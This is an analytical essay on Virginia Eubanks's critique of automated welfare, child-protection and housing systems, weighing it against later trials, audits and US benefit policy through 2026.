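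The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights cases, judged the tool much less favourably in their 2023 audit. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group reported that the tool was biased in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* argues that designers make policy when they choose one model over another, and that the public may then mistake the result for science. For example, the designers chose to show screeners only the highest score of any child in the home. Larger families have more chances of a high score, and calls about black children tend to involve more children. The audit and the before-and-after study could both be right, because a biased tool may still leave a smaller gap than screeners did without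 it.

**Injuries to children.** The best test so far is Grimon and Mills's randomised trial of a similar score, also built by Vaithianathan's team, in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers could see the score for a randomly chosen group of households but not for the others. The trial covered 4,681 children. Those in households with a visible score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). That result is only just significant by the usual standard, and the researchers had not chosen the index in advance. Black children made up 4% of the sample, so the trial offers little evidence about race in Allegheny County, where half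 the calls involve a black child.

The Colorado tool is also less intrusive for families and less restrictive for staff. It relies mainly on past child welfare records, nearly all of which the teams could already look up. No score forced an investigation, and the researchers' simulations suggest that a mandatory threshold would have made decisions worse, which counts against Allegheny County's rule for high scores. Despite its narrower data, the Colorado model had an AUC of 0.76, against 0.72 for Allegheny's in 2019, probably because it was trained on about 500,000 past cases across many counties. Allegheny County might therefore be able to stop using its most intrusive records with little loss of accuracy if it could train its model on more cases.

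People who use these tools don't always follow them. A technical fault once gave Allegheny screeners some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were less likely to follow those. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Wildeman used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match a score. They often explained that the score gave too much weight to the past and didn't reflect the family's present situation. If that is typical, such tools may do less good than their supporters expect and less harm than their critics expect.

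Allegheny County was still using its tool in October 2026. The website of its Department of Human Services said the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". In 2024 the department had described the prediction more exactly, as the chance that a judge would order the child's removal from home. The newer wording obscures the difference between harm and removal, which Eubanks had complained about.

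A tool can fail both questions and still leave families better off. The Colorado score gave parents no new power, and well-off parents might well refuse to have their own families scored. Yet fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and the county investigated no more families than before. The evidence for Allegheny's tool is weaker, because no randomised trial of it has measured children's injuries. Eubanks's rule that a single "no" should stop a tool still seems too strict for child protection, where doing without the tool may also hurt children. A "no" would work better as a reason to demand a trial before an agency adopts the tool. Allegheny County had been scoring families for four years when the Colorado trial began.

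## Why Eubanks puts ending poverty before better technology

Data science students often ask Eubanks for a five-point plan to avoid the harms in her book. She says in UVA Data Points that she doesn't have one. The answer she gave Adler-Bell was "join in social movements, and end poverty everywhere, and forever". In the discussion with Davidow and colleagues she set out most of the reasoning behind it:

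1. The designers in Los Angeles and Allegheny County were capable, well-meaning people who did most of what critics of algorithms ask. They were largely open about how their tools worked, kept them under public control and let some of the people affected help with the design.
2. Their systems still "profile, police, and punish the poor".
3. So neither bad intentions nor careless design can be the main cause.
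4. The cause is a belief that poverty happens only to a small minority who probably have something wrong with them. If people believe that, it seems reasonable to test applicants' morals before helping them.
5. While the belief lasts, the country will pay to sort poor people but won't pay for enough help, and better engineering will only improve the sorting. As the book puts it, "We manage the poor so that we do not have to eradicate poverty."

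### What two cases can support

The first step in Eubanks's argument gives the designers too much credit. Los Angeles let police get homeless people's details without a warrant, and Allegheny County made investigation mandatory above a certain score. The Colorado score had no such threshold and used far fewer kinds of records, and children's injuries still fell. Better design was possible, so politics can't explain all the harm that remained in her two cases.

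Two American cases also can't show that American beliefs are the cause without cases from other countries to compare. Eubanks offered some at her Brisbane event with Henman. New Zealand turned down an early version of the child protection tool before its designers took the idea to Pittsburgh, which suggests that politics decides whether an agency uses such a tool. But Australia sent about 800,000 letters under Robodebt, an automated scheme that claimed back benefits from people who often owed nothing, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over a similar scandal. Both countries have universal health cover and a national safety net. Means tests and fear of fraud can apparently produce punitive systems even where the state provides more than the United States does.

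Software can also restrain prejudice. Jon Lebkowsky, who worked on an eligibility system in Texas in the 1980s and 1990s, told Eubanks in the online discussion that the system based decisions on income, resources and household size. He said this made it hard for caseworkers to be punitive, but also hard for them to give extra help.

In her Issues in Science and Technology review, Stephanie Wykstra reads the book as making the more modest claim that technology, as these agencies use it, does little for people in need unless society also spends more on them. This claim doesn't depend on what Americans believe about the poor, and the Los Angeles case supports it well.

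### A floor instead of a test

Eubanks told CityLab (2018) that the old distinction between deserving and undeserving poor had made public assistance "more of a moral thermometer than a floor". She wants universal floors, meaning a minimum of income, housing or care that everyone gets without having to deserve it. The Jotwell review summarizes her remedy as more resources and fewer requirements, and calls homelessness a carpentry problem rather than a data problem. At Harvard Law School she said that people elsewhere see unsheltered homelessness as a human rights violation, while Americans treat it as a systems engineering problem.

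Eubanks's main evidence for a universal approach is that poverty is common. She told Davidow and colleagues that 51% of Americans spend some time under the poverty line during their working lives, from age 20 to 64, and that two-thirds "of us" use means-tested aid. *Automating Inequality* credits the first figure to the sociologist Mark Rank and defines it as spending at least a year below the line. The book says that two-thirds "of them" use such aid, which could mean two-thirds of the 51%, about a third of all Americans. Rank's research supports the larger number. In *Welfare Use as a Life Course Event* (2002), he and Thomas Hirschl used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968, to estimate that about two-thirds of all Americans use a means-tested programme during their working years.

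These figures show that poverty is not rare, but they include a student who was poor for one year alongside someone who has been poor for decades. In any single year, only about one American in nine is below the official line. Many of the 51% may never think of themselves as poor, so probably far fewer people would campaign for a floor. The figures also don't rule out means tests, since an agency can check income without judging anyone's character.

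Eubanks is hopeful about a guaranteed basic income, but SuperSummary quotes her objection that pilot schemes usually pay so little that families "would find it difficult to build financial stability for the next generation", even if they also did low-wage work.

Larger trials have since given mixed results. Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, compared 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week and spent more on food, rent and transport. Their stress and mental health improved at first, but the improvements faded. In the Baby's First Years trial, mothers received either $333 or $20 a month from their child's birth. Noble and colleagues reported in 2025 that the larger payment had made no significant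 difference to the children's development by age four.

Eubanks could say that $333 a month is the kind of low payment she warned about. That defence is weaker for the other trial, where payments were about 40% of an average participant's household income. But both schemes gave extra cash to people chosen by income, ended after a few years and left the existing benefits system in place, so neither tested a permanent income floor that would make the caseworker's questions unnecessary. Such a floor would also be expensive, since paying $1,000 a month to some 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year before taxes recovered any of it from the better off.

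Eubanks looks to the Poor People's Campaign, which Martin Luther King Jr. announced shortly before his assassination in 1968. Infighting and government persecution then tore his organisation apart. She says the country's failure to take up King's call led to the "astonishing, sophisticated technologies" that now automate discrimination. She praises a later movement, the Poor People's Economic Human Rights Campaign, and thinks that people's own stories are the best way to change how Americans see poverty. She sees caseworkers as possible allies. In the 1960s, 8,000 of them went on strike in New York City for better treatment of welfare recipients as well as themselves.

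The pandemic showed that policy can change much faster than campaigners expect. Eubanks noted in Brisbane that Congress gave unemployment benefits to gig workers almost overnight, after everyone had called it impossible. She also admitted that this period was short. An emergency caused the change, and the movement she hopes for was not strong enough to keep it.

### Ranking people for housing

Eubanks asked Adler-Bell whether Americans are comfortable with triage for basic human rights. She suspects the Los Angeles tool is an "empathy override" that officials use because choosing among tens of thousands of homeless people themselves is unbearable. She said she wanted a different pie, and that a more sophisticated tool would only divide the same rotten one more precisely.

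But someone has to decide now who gets a vacant flat. Without a score, it goes to whoever queued first, won a lottery or impressed a caseworker, and just as many people are left without housing. A lottery would spare applicants the questions about drugs and sexual assault, but it would also pass over people who are likely to die on the street. Wykstra thinks the scoring tool may well be better than no tool at directing help to the people in most urgent need.

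Eubanks's objection is stronger as a claim about how ranking affects public opinion. If a score makes scarcity look well managed, voters may feel less pressure to end it. Los Angeles offers some evidence against this. In November 2024, after a decade of scoring, county voters replaced a temporary quarter-cent sales tax for homeless services with a permanent half-cent one.

The scoring has changed since the book came out. OrgCode, the consultancy that helped to create the survey, announced in 2020 that it would phase the survey out. In 2023 Colin Lecher and Maddy Varner of The Markup, a news site that investigates algorithms, analysed Los Angeles surveys from 2016 to 2021 and found that white people received top-priority scores more often than black and Latino people. One likely reason is that people scored higher if they told a stranger about addiction or mental illness, which is riskier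 for anyone with cause to fear the police or child protection services. Researchers at the University of Southern California and UCLA worked with the regional homeless agency on clearer questions and new weights, which led to a replacement, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool.

A better survey could correct who gets priority for housing, but it couldn't add homes. The county counted 72,308 homeless people in 2025, up from 57,794 in 2017. In November 2025 the federal housing department tried to limit permanent housing to about 30% of its main homelessness grants, and states and cities sued to stop it. The county opened its own homelessness department in January 2026 and planned to move its money and programmes there from the regional agency that July. Decisions like these affect how many people get a home far more than the survey's questions do.

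### Fairness as the wrong goal

In 2018 Eubanks still talked about building better tools, with "gears" to cope with inequality. By the Brisbane talk in November 2022, she thought it was a mistake to ask how to make automated benefit decisions fairer. She argued that a system can cut millions of people off from help and still be unbiased, as long as it cuts everyone off equally. She wanted people to ask instead how to end "the war on the poor".

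She also said that some data are "just too dirty" ever to use. She had made this point in New Zealand in 2019, in a debate with an ethicist who had reviewed the Allegheny tool. To her surprise, he agreed, and gave the example of American policing records, which racist practices had shaped. She asked why child protection was different. He answered that it was supportive rather than punitive, but the families she had interviewed had experienced it as both.

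A ban on dirty data is too broad if it covers every record that prejudice has influenced, because the screeners' judgments in Allegheny County were also skewed. A more useful rule would depend on whether anyone can check the predictions against something the agency doesn't control. The Colorado trial could check them against injuries treated in hospitals. Eubanks's "never" seems right for a tool that predicts arrests and is judged by arrests, because it has no such check.

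Eubanks's main example of software built on suspicion is Pondera's fraud detection program, which California used during the pandemic. The program gives each person on benefits a fraud score. One of its warning signs is a long journey to buy groceries, which is normal for people who live far from a supermarket.

Her account of the case has the wrong dates, at least in the transcript. It places the review in December 2022 and says that a strike team the governor formed in July 2021 found that 600,000 flagged claims were legitimate. The Legislative Analyst's Office's report *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) dates the review to December 2020. The governor announced the strike team in July 2020 and it published its findings that September, so it can't have assessed claims that were flagged in December.

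The report confirms her main figures: a fraud consultant flagged 1.1 million of nearly 10 million claims, and 600,000 of those were legitimate. It adds that these legitimate claimants went several weeks without payments. A September summary by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) puts the number of legitimate claims flagged at "more than 600,000". Neither document names the consultant, but the *fraud tools assessment report 2023* (2023) from EDD, the state's benefits agency, lists Pondera as one of the agency's main fraud-detection tools.

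Of the 1.1 million claims the software flagged, 600,000, or 55%, were flagged wrongly. Eubanks calls this 55% the software's "false positive rate" and says the software did worse than flipping a coin. But a false positive rate is the share of all legitimate claims that get flagged. Here it would be about 6%, if the other 500,000 flagged claims were all fraudulent and the software missed no fraud. On the same assumptions, a coin would have flagged 5 million claims and been wrong about 95% of them.

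Those assumptions favour the software. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that people with legitimate claims may not have answered the state's identity checks because they had already used up their benefits or given up in frustration, so more than 55% of the flags could have been wrong. The office also thinks that fraud normally affects under 1% of claims in the state's own programme, and that most of the pandemic fraud hit temporary federal benefits. This supports Eubanks's view that officials exaggerate fraud by ordinary claimants.

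Even a fairly selective tool did great harm because the state treated a flag as proof. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that the state could have notified people and given them 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their payments. That would have prevented most of the harm without changing the politics of poverty.

### Whether reform can wait

The same report makes a good case for immediate repairs. When California workers appealed refusals of unemployment benefits, judges overturned more than half of them, compared with less than a quarter in the rest of the country. The office estimates that wrongful refusals cost workers between $500 million and $1 billion a year. It says the problems "do not call for fundamental reforms" and proposes more than a dozen smaller changes, such as no longer asking people for wage histories the state already holds.

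But the report also traces these failures to the basic design of the programme. Employers pay for it, and their taxes rise when former workers claim benefits, so they and the agency have a lasting reason to resist claims. Small repairs may not last while that incentive remains, as Eubanks would expect.

Eubanks does accept some reforms. In Brisbane she called better procurement rules "incredibly important", because an agency can refuse the worst terms before it signs a contract. She also backed laws that would limit data collection to the minimum, and wanted to stop companies and agencies from trying out untested tools on the poorest communities. She had earlier asked the Allegheny tool's academic designers what they would do if a future administration misused it. They said they would try to get a contract clause that let them object, but Eubanks wanted something closer to a kill switch.

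Ben Green, a data scientist who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, gives his profession a larger role. His book *Algorithmic Realism* appeared in October 2026. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) says the "ultimate test" of an algorithm is its impact in practice, and criticises his field for concentrating on mathematical properties such as accuracy. His method covers a whole project, from choosing the problem to retiring the tool.

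Green's experience supports much of Eubanks's argument. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, about a model he helped build for Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment. The city didn't have the money to repair or demolish them, and the website stopped working soon after his team left. He also worked on an algorithm meant to prevent shootings, then saw police departments use similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them.

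A project in Boston went better. The ambulance service wanted to reach patients faster. Guillaud (2026) recounts in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* that Green found many calls came from people who needed social services rather than emergency medicine. These calls clustered in a few neighbourhoods in the late afternoon and early evening. Instead of the more obvious approach of working out where to station ambulances, Green proposed a separate community assistance team, which gave those people better care and freed ambulances for emergencies. This is Green's own account, but it shows how data can help make the case for a new service, though Boston still had to pay for the team. Green now hopes that data scientists will contribute to "coalitional strategies for change" and stop expecting to solve social problems by themselves.

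### Benefit checks in 2025 and 2026

A law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 tests both positions. By January 1, 2027, states must require many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or that they have an income of at least $580 a month, unless they are exempt. States must also check these people's eligibility every six months instead of once a year. They spent 2026 preparing their computer systems for these changes. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work rule alone to leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034.

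Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018 and at first made people report their hours through a website. More than 18,000 people lost coverage within months. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers et al., 2019) found no increase in employment and estimated that over 95% of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt. Most of those who lost coverage therefore lost it because of paperwork, much as people had in Indiana.

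Automation is also spreading to people who are not poor, as Eubanks predicted. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began a trial in six states, where companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. A clinician must confirm each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money they save, which gives them a reason to refuse requests.

The new Medicaid law requires states to look for proof of work in records they already have, such as payroll data, before asking the person for it. A state that does this well could keep many eligible people insured, and they need that system in January, so it can't wait until poverty ends. But someone whose employer won't give her more than 60 hours a month at the federal minimum wage earns $435. She would still lose her coverage if no exemption applied, and only Congress can change the work requirement.
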